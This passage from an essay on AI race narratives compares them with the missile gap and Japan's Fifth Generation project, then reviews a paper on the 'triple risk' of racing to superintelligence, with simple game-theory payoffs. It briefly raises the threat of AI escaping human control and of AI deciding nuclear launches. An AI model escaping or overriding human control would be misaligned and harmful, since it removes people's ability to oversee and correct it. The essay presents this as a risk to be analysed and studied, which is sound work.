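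President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because American spy planes had found so few missiles. But the flights were secret and covered only part of the Soviet Union, so the Air Force could argue that the missiles were somewhere else. Satellites settled the question after the first successful one returned its film in August 1960. Within about a year, intelligence agencies had enough photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet missiles sharply.

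By then the false estimate had affected American policy. Kennedy sped up missile production in early 1961, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no gap. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now far behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970.

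This closely resembles the four steps, but the Soviet Union was already building missiles and had other reasons to want more. The mistake probably sped up an existing arms race rather than creating one.

### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason logically and understand ordinary language. The following year Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan could take the lead in computing from the United States and called for a national effort in response. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold AI software, so he stood to benefit if the government took his advice.

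Fearing Japanese competition, other governments responded quickly. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years, and Britain started the £350 million Alvey Programme. The European Community followed with ESPRIT in 1984. American computer companies set up a joint research company, and Congress relaxed antitrust law to make such cooperation easier.

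The Japanese project built working machines but fell well short of its aims. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few people wanted specialised ones, and in 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone. The project had a fixed end date, published its research and welcomed foreign scientists, so outsiders could compare the results with the promises.

In this case the story led to American and European programmes but no lasting race, and Japan did not answer them with a crash effort of its own. Few people expected the winner to gain military control of the world, so falling behind for a few years was tolerable. The main cost of the mistake was money, some of which paid for useful research.

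### How AI differs from the two precedents

In both cases, people with inside knowledge and something to gain helped spread the alarm. Rendall and colleagues see the same pattern in lobbying by American technology companies today, though AI differs from the two earlier cases in other respects.

Satellites could count missile launchers, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. That is true of secret models and government intentions. But anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, which no American could do with a Soviet missile in 1958, and these tests show that Chinese developers are close behind. The doubtful part of today's story is therefore what the Chinese government wants, which is harder to observe.

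Better information may also calm people less than it did in 1961, when it showed Americans that they were far ahead. Tests of Chinese models show only a small American lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes earlier research in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely, because the players spend less on safety.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about checking compliance with a treaty. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that would be visible to satellites. They also argue that the checks need not be perfect, because neither side would want to cheat if it trusted the other even moderately. They concede that checking would become harder if developers could spread the training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Satellite images also cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing.

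The Fifth Generation project was a government programme, while the strongest American AI companies are private and compete mainly with one another. If every politician stopped mentioning China, OpenAI and Anthropic would still want to beat each other, and Chinese leaders might feel threatened by that contest too. A game with two governments leaves out the rivalry between companies, so it probably exaggerates how much official talk can start or stop a race.

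The AI researcher Katja Grace described another difference in Time in 2023. She argued that one side in a classic arms race can at least hope to get ahead and win, but that the AI itself may win an AI race.

### "Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race"

Rendall and colleagues focus on this danger in their October 2026 paper. They argue that a country that races to superintelligence takes three risks: it could lose the race, it could provoke a war, and whoever wins could lose control of what they have built. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races.

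The risk of war has several sources. Faster weapons leave less time for decisions, and a nuclear power that is falling behind might let AI decide when to launch. If neither side can measure the other's AI well, both may expect to win a war. A country might also attack first if it feared its rival would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. But the paper also gives reasons to doubt that a country would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed rival would be extremely dangerous.

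The first of these doubts also weakens the self-fulfilling argument. If Chinese leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, American speeches about it may not provoke them. Amadori and colleagues quote a partial answer from Ó hÉigeartaigh, that officials who expect nothing so dramatic may still want their country to lead in an important technology, and that this can justify some of the same actions.

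On the third risk, Rendall and colleagues argue that it is quicker to build AGI without making it safe, so countries in a race would spend less time on safety, share less research and tell the public less. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this requires China to wait peacefully while it falls behind, and the American government to choose safety over speed. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

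They recommend that the United States fund safety research and share the results, even with China. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The proposal does not require much trust, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But some safety research also makes AI more useful, so a government may hesitate to share it.

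*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the three authors, had already denied that an AGI race was under way. The new paper keeps that position but warns that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. The warning is reasonable, but the paper presents no new evidence that American talk has changed Chinese policy.

### The cost of underestimating a rival

The best counterargument is that underestimating a rival is also dangerous. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. More recently, DeepSeek's R1 surprised many Americans.

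The first game supports this reply. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0 instead of 2, so it loses 2 by choosing wrongly. A country that races while its rival holds back gets 3 instead of 4, so it loses only 1. A country should therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least twice as likely to hold back as to race.

However, the people surprised by DeepSeek had underestimated what Chinese engineers could do, and some had probably believed the story that China only copies. They had not overlooked a secret government race to AGI. Regular tests of Chinese models would protect against such underestimates without requiring anyone to assume the worst about China's intentions.

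The losses from each mistake also change if the countries play more than once. Suppose a country wrongly holds back, sees that its rival is racing, and races from then on. It loses 2 once. But if it wrongly races and the rival responds by racing for good, it loses 1 in the first round and 2 in every later round, because both countries now get 2 when they could have had 4. By the second round, overestimating the rival has led to the larger total loss. This assumes that a country can recover from one bad round, but it may not get a second if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage.
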